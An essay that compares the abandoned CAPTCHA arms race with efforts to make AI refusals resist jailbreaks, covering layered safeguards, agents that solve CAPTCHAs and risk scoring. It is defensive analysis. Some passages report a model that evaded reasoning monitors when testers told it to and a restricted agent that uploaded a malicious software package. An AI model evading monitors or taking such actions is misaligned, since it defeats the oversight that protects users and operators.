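# Security arms races that defenders abandoned, and what they imply for the safeguards on AI models

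## Arms races in security and the safeguards on AI models

Companies that build large AI models, including the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Some users look for ways around those refusals, the companies patch what they find, and the users look again. Website owners went through a similar contest with CAPTCHAs, automated tests that most people can pass and that current programs should fail. They spent years making the tests harder, and when programs learned to solve them, many owners stopped trying to build a test that programs couldn't pass and began to judge visitors by other signs. When, if ever, should AI developers likewise stop trying to make refusals harder to get around and defend something else instead?

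That depends on what refusals contribute to a developer's safeguards, meaning all the measures it puts around a model to prevent misuse. It also depends on what "giving up" means, since people use the phrase for several different decisions.

### Why moving second helps the attacker

An arms race is a contest in which each improvement by attackers or defenders prompts a response from the other side, as when burglars adapt to new locks. Plenty of safety work has no such opponent. A good seat belt, for example, stays good because car crashes do not adapt to it. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) apply the term to computer security in general and warn that research on language models may repeat the wasted effort of earlier rounds.

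Attackers use jailbreaks against AI models, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and adjusts to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, includes tests with automated adaptive attackers, which probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy over several turns. When an attacker is allowed n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

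Most of the attacker's advantage comes from needing only one success. If each attempt independently has a probability p of working, the defence survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the defence has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. An adaptive attacker should do better than this, because they can learn something from each failure about where the defence is weak. The attacker can also reuse a success. A universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, might cost $10,000 in expert time to find, or $10 per request if it is used for a thousand requests.

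Moving second gives the attacker this advantage only if the defence stays the same while the attacker experiments, and if each experiment takes little effort and carries little penalty. A developer that bans an account after its third suspicious attempt limits n, the number of attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account. A developer that closes a hole overnight has itself moved second, and the attacker has to start again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, describes retesting against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and a round-the-clock programme for responding to new ones.

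OpenAI's public documents omit details of its defences that might help attackers, and this probably buys time. But Schwinn and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret, because whoever uncovers the secret puts the whole system at risk. They point to a decade of work on image classifiers, in which later evaluations broke most new heuristic defences, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

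They also give a definition that explains why such defences looked good at first. For an input x, a model f and a set C(x) of altered inputs open to the attacker, the quantity of interest is the largest change in output that any alteration can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here d measures the distance between two outputs. Any attack that researchers find gives a lower bound on δ*. Only a mathematical certificate gives an upper bound, and such certificates have mostly failed to scale even to large image datasets. A failed attack alone therefore doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attacker was weak. Language models also have no agreed d, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and by how much.

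### What counts as abandoning a defence

A defence is abandoned when its owner no longer relies on it as the main barrier, even if it stays in use as a minor one. An AI developer could abandon refusals in two ways. It could drop them by ending refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and letting the model answer everything. Or it could demote them, so that the model still turns away casual requests but the developer relies on something else, such as vetting customers, to stop determined people.

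A developer can change the goal of a defence without abandoning the defence. Refusals can remain the main barrier while the developer stops expecting them to prevent every attack and expects them to make attacks more expensive or time-consuming. When the goal is prevention, a single working jailbreak is a failure. With the new goal, the developer judges refusals by their cost to break, meaning the money or expert time needed to find a working attack, so a jailbreak that takes a specialist team three months may count as a success for the defence.

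*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a 2025 explainer from the American policy group ARI, describes the aim of security as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail. Much of the security profession already thinks this way. Better refusals make attacks more difficult and expensive, but a person who fails to jailbreak a model and walks away has risked very little. Making attacks riskier requires consequences for the account or the person.

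OpenAI's documents for Astra contain both goals, friction and prevention. On biology and chemistry, OpenAI expects that a would-be attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. It therefore worries less about any single answer slipping past one layer, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". On cybersecurity, the stated goal is prevention, and safeguards must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. The difference is partly due to the level of capability, since Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, while the friction argument concerns the lower "High" threshold in biology and chemistry. But it also fits the nature of the harms, because friction is a sensible goal where the attacker needs many answers and a much weaker one where a single answer or finished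 exploit is enough.

### The layers around a deployed model

Refusal training is one of several barriers. Developers differ in the details, but a request to a leading commercial model typically meets five layers, in this order:

| Layer | What it works from | Kind of defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | Identity, payment, vetting, past record | Access-based |
| Input classifier | The text of the request | Content-based |
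| The model's trained refusal | The request and the conversation so far | Content-based |
| Monitors on reasoning and output | The model's working, its answer, its actions | Mostly content-based |
| Later review of the account | Many requests over days or weeks | Monitoring-based |

A content-based defence checks what a request or an answer contains. An access-based defence limits who can use a capability, by identity, payment, vetting or contract. A monitoring-based defence tracks behaviour over time and acts on suspicious accounts, during or after the event. Engineers also use "monitor" for a program that reads one request or one answer, but such a program is a content-based defence.

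Account checks can determine how strict the content-based layers are, as well as who gets access. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In AI safeguards, it is usually a separate, smaller model that flags harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a freely downloadable classifier that sits between the user and the main model. Whoever runs the application decides what happens to a flagged request. They may block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user for clarification, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. They can also set different thresholds on the classifier's score for different applications, such as a research tool and a consumer chatbot.

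The next safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, treats this training as the first line of defence. That is right as a matter of design, although a request reaches the input classifier before it reaches the model. The paper reports that the training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and that separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most advanced models. Because classifiers that read text add delay and computation, the paper focuses on probes, which read the model's internal activity and need less computation.

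Monitors then check what the model produces. When activity looks unsafe, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement, according to a company statement quoted by SC Media. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that follows the model's written reasoning and actions in real time. It mainly looks for the model exceeding its authority, rather than for users with bad intentions. Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers instructed it to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 the company was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses.

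The last layer reviews the account's history. SC Media reports that OpenAI combines automated and human review and weighs severity and repeat behaviour. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. How much a reviewer can see depends on what the company keeps. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, retains conversations with its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The article also reports that OpenAI's checks for customers with no-retention agreements had covered one session at a time, and that OpenAI is previewing a system that looks for patterns across conversations and passes the company only a signal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists both classifiers and end-user monitoring among the measures its members use or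 are researching.

ARI calculates that if each of five layers blocks 90% of attacks, and they fail independently, only 0.001% get through all five. Nearly all of that result depends on the assumption of independence. If the five layers missed exactly the same requests, 10% would get through, ten thousand times as many. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that layers which judge content tend to miss the same requests, so stacking them helps little. A layer that uses different information should therefore add more protection than another that judges the same text.

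### One chemistry question on its way through

A process chemist might ask an AI model why a reaction that went well in a small flask overheats in a batch ten times larger. The textbook answer is that heat production grows with volume while cooling grows with surface area, and a vessel of the same shape with ten times the volume has less than five times the surface. Students learn this as a safety rule, but someone making an illegal product in quantity has the same problem. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

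The account check relies on a name, a payment card and perhaps a university email address, none of which shows why the person is making a particular request. A thief with a trusted chemist's login would also pass the check, and OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for.

The input classifier receives one innocuous sentence. Its operator could make it strict enough to block the question anyway, but this would cause more false refusals, where a system declines or blocks a legitimate request. There would be many of these because so many askers are honest. If a million people ask questions like this one and ten of them mean harm, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions stops about ten thousand honest people to catch at most ten others. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that blocking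 at the input made responses safer but reduced the share of requests that got a useful response. Two gentler methods, warning the model to be careful and rewriting harmful parts of its answer, did best overall. OpenAI also warned users before Astra's release that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

The model can use the rest of the conversation to judge the question. A well-trained model may refuse if the user named an illegal product ten messages earlier, but it can't verify a user's claim to work in a paint factory. An output monitor can also examine the answer, which helps when a bland question produces a dangerously specific reply, but in this case the reply is a paragraph from a textbook.

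Only the later review might find a pattern across messages. The same account may have asked forty such questions in three weeks, each about one step in making the same substance, which no single message would show. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, relays OpenAI's view that the most serious risks are not always visible in a single interaction. It also quotes an analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that a system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time.

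By then, though, the user already has the forty answers. Whether that matters depends on how much more help the person needs. The same consideration made friction a reasonable goal for biology and a doubtful one for finished exploits. If a user spreads the questions over several accounts or companies, each reviewer sees only some of them. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to review, because anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and alter them.

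### Lost contests are a biased sample

CAPTCHA puzzles, copy protection on music and games, and a long series of defences for image classifiers make a discouraging list, partly because it includes only contests that defenders abandoned. Such a list cannot show how often defenders lose, and it is a poor guide to why they lose. If attackers could probe easily and without limit in every case on the list, that might be why the defenders lost, but such probing might be just as common in contests that defenders are still fighting.

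The record that Schwinn and colleagues describe is closer to a proper count, since it covers newly proposed defences in general, and most of them failed. But those were mostly academic proposals that didn't change after publication, and nobody was ready to repair them quickly when they broke. Publicity also skews the evidence, because successful attacks lead to papers and headlines while failed ones usually go unreported. Jailbreaks that their finders keep secret also go unreported, which biases the record the other way.

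Mail providers have filtered spam for decades, and people still use email, even though spammers adapt and can test their messages against the filters from their own accounts. One case is weak evidence of how often such defences last, but it shows that defenders do not always have to abandon a defence that adaptive attackers can probe. It can also be compared with the defences that were abandoned to look for what made the difference.

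## How CAPTCHA puzzles were beaten

CAPTCHAs are a good first case because their inventors wrote down exactly what the defence assumed. They wanted to stop programs from abusing websites, as happened in November 1999 when the news site Slashdot asked readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that voted for their university thousands of times. Students at MIT replied with their own program the next day, and MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032. No other school reached 1,000. Such programs did more harm to free email providers, where they opened thousands of accounts every minute.

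*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, formally defined a test that would keep automated programs out. Yahoo was already using one of their designs, in which new users had to read a distorted word.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

The definition concerns a test V, a program that sets a challenge and accepts or rejects whoever answers. The success of a person or program over V is the probability that V accepts them. V is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

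- At least a fraction α of the human population has success greater than β over V.
- There is a hard AI problem P and a program A such that, if any program B has success greater than η over V, A can use B to solve P.

For example, if α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.1, at least 95% of people would pass the test more than 90% of the time, and anyone whose program passed more than 10% of the time could use it to solve an open problem in AI. An AI problem here consists of a set of questions, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answers. A program solves the problem to the standard (δ, τ) if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is hard if no current program meets that standard and AI researchers agree that it would be difficult to write one that does.

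The security of the test therefore depends on what researchers believe at a given time. Cryptography relies on similar beliefs, since nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. But von Ahn and colleagues conceded that many AI researchers expected programs to solve every hard AI problem eventually. In their view, nobody could prove that programs must fail the test, because the human brain is a program that passes it.

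Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a CAPTCHA must work even if the attacker knows everything about it except its random choices. A test that drew its questions from a secret book would not qualify, because an attacker who obtained the book could pass without any advance in AI.

Von Ahn and colleagues defended this foundation with a "win-win" argument. If nobody breaks the test, websites can tell people from programs, and if somebody does, AI has gained a solution to a useful problem. A fast factoring method, by contrast, would mainly help people break codes. But the two wins go to different people, because a site whose puzzle is beaten by a better image-reading program soon has more spam accounts, however useful the program is elsewhere.

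The argument also assumes that attackers have to solve the AI problem. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 years of designs and attacks, lists several attacks that avoided the problem by exploiting flaws in a particular puzzle. One passed an image test called HumanAuth 92% of the time, and another, which needed very few resources, passed a sliding puzzle called Capy 65.1% of the time. In such cases the site lost a barrier without any gain for AI research. Strictly speaking, these tests never met the 2003 definition, since a program could pass them without solving anything hard, but this became clear only after an attack succeeded.

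Cryptographers can also adjust when attackers get stronger. If they think someone can factor 1,024-bit numbers, they can move to 2,048-bit numbers, and most of the extra work falls on the attacker. Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that AI problems have no such security parameter. CAPTCHA designers have no setting that makes a distorted word twice as hard for programs to read but no harder for people.

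They did see one advantage over encryption. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for years, so it must withstand programs that nobody has written yet. A CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time a visitor has to answer it, because a solver written next year can't reverse a site's refusal to register someone today. If programs learn to solve a site's puzzle, the site can therefore replace it, as long as there is another problem that people solve better than programs do.

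### Repetition and the human-machine gap

The human-machine gap is the success rate of people on a test minus that of the best program, or β − η in the notation above. Von Ahn and colleagues showed how to widen any positive gap almost to 1 by setting several puzzles in a row, which makes repetition the closest thing to a longer key.

Suppose that people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program passes 10% of the time. If a site demands two passes in a row, the program's success falls to 1%, but people's falls to 81%. Demanding at least three passes out of five works better, because people then get through about 99% of the time and the program a little under 1%. In general, a site sets m puzzles and accepts anyone who passes more than k of them. To accept people with probability at least 1 − ε and programs with probability at most ε, it needs a number of puzzles that grows as

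m = O( ln(1/ε) / (β − η)² )

Because the formula squares the gap, the number of puzzles needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. If the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a site needs (0.8/0.1)², or 64, times as many. A site that used to need five puzzles would need about 320, which would take a visitor 53 minutes at ten seconds each. Repetition doesn't help at all when the gap is zero, and when programs do better than people, it mostly shuts out people.

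Asirra asked users to sort a dozen photographs into cats and dogs, so a program had to classify all twelve correctly to pass. Guerar and colleagues report a program that classified single photographs with 82.7% accuracy but passed the whole test only 10.3% of the time. With 99% accuracy on each photograph, a program would pass about 89% of the time, so the protection from requiring twelve correct answers would disappear quickly as classifiers improved.

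The calculation assumes that each round is independent, and that assumption is doubtful for some people. A colour-blind visitor who can't solve one red-and-green puzzle can't solve five either. These people fall outside the fraction α in the definition, and a site that relies on repetition has to offer them another way in.

### Distorted text, 1997 to 2014

The search engine AltaVista introduced the first practical CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from manipulating its rankings. It only had to defeat the text-recognition software then on sale, and it worked well. In 2000 von Ahn and Blum, working with Yahoo, produced Gimpy, which required users to type three of seven distorted words, and the simpler EZ-Gimpy, which showed one.

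Mori and Malik broke the EZ-Gimpy and Gimpy puzzles in 2003, the same year as the formal definition of a CAPTCHA. Their program passed EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and Gimpy 33%, and later work reached 99% on EZ-Gimpy. Even at 33%, a program that kept trying would get an account every three attempts on average.

In 2005 Chellapilla, Simard and colleagues broke several more text puzzles with machine learning. They suggested that designers rely on segmentation, which means working out where one character ends and the next begins. Microsoft, Google and Yahoo used puzzles that made segmentation hard, and in 2008 Yan and El Ahmad showed that programs could break these too. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a study of an alternative design, cites a reported break rate of 60% for the puzzle on Microsoft's Hotmail. The file-sharing site Megaupload tried a new way of overlapping characters in 2010, and El Ahmad and Yan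 later passed that puzzle 78% of the time.

Designers kept adding distortion and clutter to text puzzles, and people made more mistakes. Guerar and colleagues list this loss of usability, along with successful attacks, among the reasons text puzzles became less popular. Meanwhile, attackers relied less on knowing a particular design. Bursztein and colleagues presented a generic solver for text CAPTCHAs in August 2014.

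That year Google's researchers solved the hardest category of its reCAPTCHA text puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. They presumably had better access to reCAPTCHA examples than any outsider, so an ordinary attacker might not have matched that figure at the time. The result was still enough to convince Google to stop relying on distorted text alone. In *Are you a robot?*, the company's announcement of a new version of reCAPTCHA, Shet (2014) wrote that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". The new version relied mainly on analysing the visitor's behaviour and set a puzzle only in doubtful cases.

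Other sites kept their text puzzles for much longer. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of 10,000 popular sites, and 396 of the 2,095 used some form of distorted text. They estimate that distorted-text puzzles make up about 17% of the CAPTCHAs that visitors encounter.

### Pictures and sounds

Designers had been looking for harder problems since 2004, when recognising objects in photographs still seemed well beyond programs. Image puzzles also suited phones, where typing distorted letters was tedious. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues broke the image puzzles of both Google and Facebook, with success rates of 70.78% on Google's and 83.5% on Facebook's. Another group had success rates of 79% and 88% on two versions of Google's image puzzle and 90% on the puzzle used by China's railway booking site. According to Guerar and colleagues, most breaks of major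 image designs came between 2013 and 2018.

Google's image grids stayed in wide use anyway. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues published another attack on them in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*. Wu and colleagues estimate that image grids still make up about 70% of the CAPTCHAs people see.

Sites also need an alternative for people who can't see the pictures, usually a recording of spoken words or digits. A program passed Google's 2017 audio version 85% of the time. If a site accepts either, an attacker can choose the easier one, so a better image puzzle doesn't protect a site whose audio puzzle is weak.

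These success rates don't form a clear trend, because each research group chose its own target and its own sample of puzzles. Guerar and colleagues also complain that many researchers kept attacking traditional designs and ignored newer ones that nobody had broken. They traced 77 designs from creation to defeat, if they were defeated, and still found that programs had broken most within a few years and with high success rates. The broken designs included puzzles that websites relied on, including those of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook.

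### General-purpose agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early attacks worked on one design or one family of designs, so a site could delay attackers by changing its puzzle. This is less effective against AI agents. An agent built on a general model can look at a web page, read the instructions and click, drag or type, so it can attempt a puzzle that nobody trained it to solve.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. It left out distorted text and simple image recognition because basic programs could already handle those. People passed 93.3% of the time, and the best agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, passed 40%. The same year, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reported that a single general agent had solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges across 26 types without training on any of them.

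Newer models then did much better on some of the same puzzle types. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro passed an animal-picking puzzle every time. On Bingo, where the solver swaps cells in a grid to complete a line, leading models passed 80–90% of the time. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten interactive puzzle types. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, and all three read distorted text perfectly. Weaker models did far worse, with Qwen-Max averaging 9%.

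Specialised training closes more of the gap. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training raised an open-weight model's score from 39% to 84%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4 on the same test. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports a trained solver that passed 71% of real-world puzzles. New models aren't always necessary. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) used models from 2025 and still raised scores on Open CaptchaWorld by 21 to 26 percentage points, reaching 46.8% at best.

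A low average for general agents can therefore be misleading. When Wu and colleagues weighted puzzle types by how often people meet them, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 40% of the time and an agent trained for the task passed 50%. Gemini solved only 54–74% of distorted-text puzzles, depending on the category, although a specialised Google program had solved 99.8% of the company's own text puzzles in 2014. An attacker could use the best program for each type of puzzle, so these scores are only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

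Some puzzles still defeated agents in 2026. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types around tasks that were awkward for agents, such as combining clues that appear over time or dragging a piece to an exact position. People passed 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds on average, while the best agent, using GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of the time. Giving a model more time to reason barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash passed 0.6% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest.

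This gap is very wide, partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed it less than 30% of the time in a pilot and people passed it more than 90% of the time. The puzzles therefore target the weaknesses of models from around the start of 2026. GPT-5.2 came out about nine months before Astra. Bingo was part of Open CaptchaWorld in May 2025, when no agent averaged more than 40%, and it was beaten less than a year later.

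Song and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 62% on harder variants of five puzzle types. When the test also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt, the best average score was 45%, and Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight puzzle types. Because this check judges behaviour as well as the answer, it already resembles risk scoring, which uses behaviour, device and history to estimate how likely a visitor is to be abusive.

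Agents sometimes fail CAPTCHAs because they are slow. Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) relays an account from an Anthropic incident report of a powerful, restricted Claude model that kept re-examining the images in a simple odd-one-out puzzle until the puzzle expired. This doesn't seem to have kept the model out for good. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), the model, Mythos 5, still uploaded a malicious software package to a public database. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* also found that long deliberation caused failures on Google's image puzzles. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and GPT-5 only 28%, according to Feedbagel's *AI Model Performance Comparison*. Slowness is probably a poor defense, since developers have many reasons besides CAPTCHAs to make agents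 faster.

A site can also keep altering its images to confuse a solver that has learned them. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes a September 2026 paper on a solver that passed 85.4% of puzzles across 16 classes and, in a simulated year-long arms race, recovered from every monthly change. A real operator would have more options than the simulated one, including switching to a new type of puzzle, but the result suggests that changing the images alone now delays solvers only briefly.

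### People who solve puzzles for a living

Long before programs could solve the harder puzzles, attackers paid people to solve them. F5, a security company, described the market as of 2020. When an attacker's program reached a CAPTCHA, it sent the puzzle to a solving service, where a worker solved it and returned the answer. The services charged $1 to $3 per 1,000 correct solutions and paid their workers about $0.40 per 1,000, or $2 to $5 a day. One service published profiles of its workers, who came from 26 countries, nearly three quarters of them from Venezuela, Indonesia or Vietnam. Some services offered technical support, or guaranteed accuracy by giving the same puzzle to several workers.

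The 2003 definition doesn't account for paid human solvers, because it concerns what programs can do on their own. A CAPTCHA may show correctly that a human solved the puzzle, but the site's operator wants to know whether a human is making each registration or purchase. F5 argues that attackers wanted scale, whether or not it came from bots, and used cheap labour to get it when programs couldn't provide it.

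Human solvers also limit how much any puzzle can cost an attacker. However hard a puzzle is for programs, the attacker can pay a person to solve it, which at 2020 rates cost 0.1 to 0.3 cents. That is enough to discourage someone who earns a hundredth of a cent from each advertisement posted in a comment section, but not someone who resells concert tickets at a profit of $50 each.

The same ceiling applies to the puzzles that agents could not solve in early 2026. Attacking Liu and colleagues' new puzzle types with GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, or at least $100 per success by their figures. An attacker would have chosen a cheaper model, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about 40 cents per success. But even that is more than a hundred times the highest price F5 gives for a human solution. A human-solving service might charge extra for a puzzle that takes 31 seconds, but even at ten times its usual price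 it would be far cheaper than the model.

By 2020, F5 considered human CAPTCHA-solving services a manageable risk, partly because security firms had learned to detect them. But the detection methods don't rely on harder puzzles, and F5 notes that some firms had developed products to replace CAPTCHAs.

### What harder puzzles cost users

Searles and Tsudik (2023), in *Observing CAPTCHAS “in the Wild”*, measured how well people solved the puzzles that websites were using. They had 1,400 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs. In the main study, 1,000 participants each solved ten types, half of them as a plain exercise and half while creating an account. Searles and Tsudik then compared the results with published figures for programs that solve CAPTCHAs.

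| Puzzle | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Programs were more accurate than people on every type of puzzle that had figures for both, and usually faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The figures for programs come from many papers, each by researchers who set out to beat a particular puzzle, whereas the participants were ordinary users with little reason to try hard. Searles and Tsudik had no answer key for distorted text, so they measured how often participants agreed with one another. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement by 20%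 on average, so the case-sensitive figures probably exaggerate how badly people read.

Still, a site would need people to pass much more often than programs, and in these figures people pass less often. If the site used the easy version of hCaptcha and required two passes in a row, people would get through about 66% of the time and the best program 96%.

Raising the difficulty widened the gap. On hCaptcha's hard setting, people's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%, and the puzzles took them longer. The hard setting of reCAPTCHA's image puzzle did not change their accuracy. People also took 27% longer on average in a realistic setting, where the puzzle was part of creating an account, than when it was the whole task. Older participants tended to be slower on almost every type of puzzle.

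In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started left before the end, even though they were being paid. Those asked to create an account were more than twice as likely to leave as those asked only to solve puzzles. Doubling the pay halved the drop-out rate in the account-creation groups but raised it by half in the puzzle-only groups. With only about 100 participants in each group, the exact rates are uncertain. Shops and booking sites don't pay their customers to persist, and they lose a sale whenever a customer gives up.

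A puzzle can sometimes be made easier for people without making it easier for programs. In *Video CAPTCHAs*, users had to suggest words that described a short video. Accepting more answers raised people's pass rate from 69.7% to 90.2%, while the pass rate of a simple attack stayed at about 5% on the same 20 videos. However, the attack passed about 13% of the time on a much larger sample, and it didn't adapt to the defence.

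Making the puzzles harder was usually not worthwhile, because it added more to users' costs than to attackers'. Roughly, if a user's time is worth $15 an hour, a ten-second puzzle costs that user about 4 cents, while an attacker who hires a solver pays at most 0.3 cents. If the site makes the puzzle take twice as long and the solving service doubles its price, the user's cost rises by about 4 cents and the attacker's by at most 0.3 cents. An attacker whose program can already solve the harder version may pay nothing extra.

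Searles and Tsudik saw two options for site owners. They could make the puzzles more complicated, which would annoy users more without guaranteeing security, or they could drop the puzzles and find another way to tell people from bots, especially where visitors create accounts or buy things in short supply.

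## Risk scoring as the replacement for the puzzle

Google had started looking for an alternative to the puzzle ten years before Searles and Tsudik recommended doing so. Google's *reCAPTCHA just got easier (but only if you're human)* (2013) announced that the company now analysed how visitors behaved before, during and after the puzzle. The distorted letters mainly gave visitors a task to do while Google collected clues about whether they were human.

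This was an early form of risk scoring, which has since become the usual defence. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) examined 350,174 popular websites and found one of four major services on 35,786 of them. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them anything. The count covers only landing pages, so it misses sites that protect just their login or checkout page. Wu and colleagues estimate that image grids make up about 70% of the CAPTCHAs people see, which is compatible with the 67% figure because people don't see v3.

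### From a visit to a decision

Suppose someone logs in to an online shop that uses reCAPTCHA v3. The page runs a Google script that collects signals in the background. These cover the visitor's past (such as Google cookies in the browser and the reputation of the internet address), the device and browser, and behaviour on the page, including cursor movements, scrolling and typing rhythm. When the visitor presses the login button, the script obtains a token, a short-lived code that stands for this attempt. The shop's server sends the token to Google with a secret key, and Google returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the visitor is more likely to be a person. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most sites use 0.5 as the cut-off.

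Google leaves the decision to the shop. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) suggests asking users with low scores for further proof, such as a code sent to their phone. The shop can also combine the score with information Google doesn't have, such as past orders, or use the score to train its own fraud model.

To choose its thresholds, the shop can compare the costs of its mistakes. Let q be the probability that a visitor is abusive, L the shop's loss from admitting an abuser and C its loss from turning away a legitimate customer. If the shop can only admit or block, it should block when

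qL > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (L + C)

A shop that loses $50 to each abuser it admits and $10 for each legitimate customer it blocks should block anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being abusive. A forum that loses one cent from each spam comment and a dollar from each lost member should block only when it is 99% sure. The shop could also use a phone check. If the check stops 80% of abusers and costs the shop an average of 50 cents per legitimate customer, because a few give up, the shop should admit visitors whose chance of being abusive is below about 1%, check those between 1% and 49%, and block the rest.

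These calculations require the shop to turn a score into a fairly accurate probability. Ousat and colleagues describe v3's scoring as opaque and warn that it can drift over time and differ between sites, so each shop has to learn from its own traffic what a score of 0.3 means. Small operators may also misread their scores. A free account covers a million scores a month. Rijo reports that after that, v3 returns 0.9 for every visitor, with no visible sign that scoring has stopped.

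### From the checkbox to device checks

Readers commenting on the 2013 announcement asked why Google showed a puzzle at all if it could already tell who was human. From December 2014, Google asked most visitors only to tick a box. It still showed doubtful cases a puzzle, partly to gather more clues. Shet reported that in one week more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic at WordPress and more than 80% at Humble Bundle, a games shop, got through without a puzzle.

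Google released a version of reCAPTCHA without the checkbox in March 2017 and reCAPTCHA v3 in October 2018. By then, Liu wrote, puzzles had moved "from a dominant to a secondary role" in detecting abuse. A site that uses v3 can still give a puzzle to visitors with low scores.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, used Google's reCAPTCHA until April 2020, then moved to hCaptcha, a rival puzzle service, because of privacy concerns and Google's decision to charge. In September 2022 it launched its own replacement, Turnstile, which Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues described in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*. Turnstile runs small tests in the background in the visitor's browser. Some require a little computation, and others check for quirks that distinguish an ordinary browser from an automated one. Cloudflare rotates the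 tests and adjusts their difficulty to the visitor.

Cloudflare said an earlier system of the same kind had cut the company's use of CAPTCHAs by 91%. Rijo adds that the average time visitors spent on a check fell from 32 seconds to about one second. A system that admitted everyone would do even better on both figures, because they measure convenience and not how well the system blocks bots.

Turnstile can also rely on device attestation, in which a device's maker confirms that the device is genuine. Apple added this to iPhones and Macs in 2022 as Private Access Tokens. Cloudflare asks Apple to validate the device, and Apple does so without sharing the data it used. Tatoris and colleagues wrote that visitors could use these tokens to prove they were human. But a token is evidence only that the device is genuine, and a program could be operating it.

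### What scoring changes for the attacker

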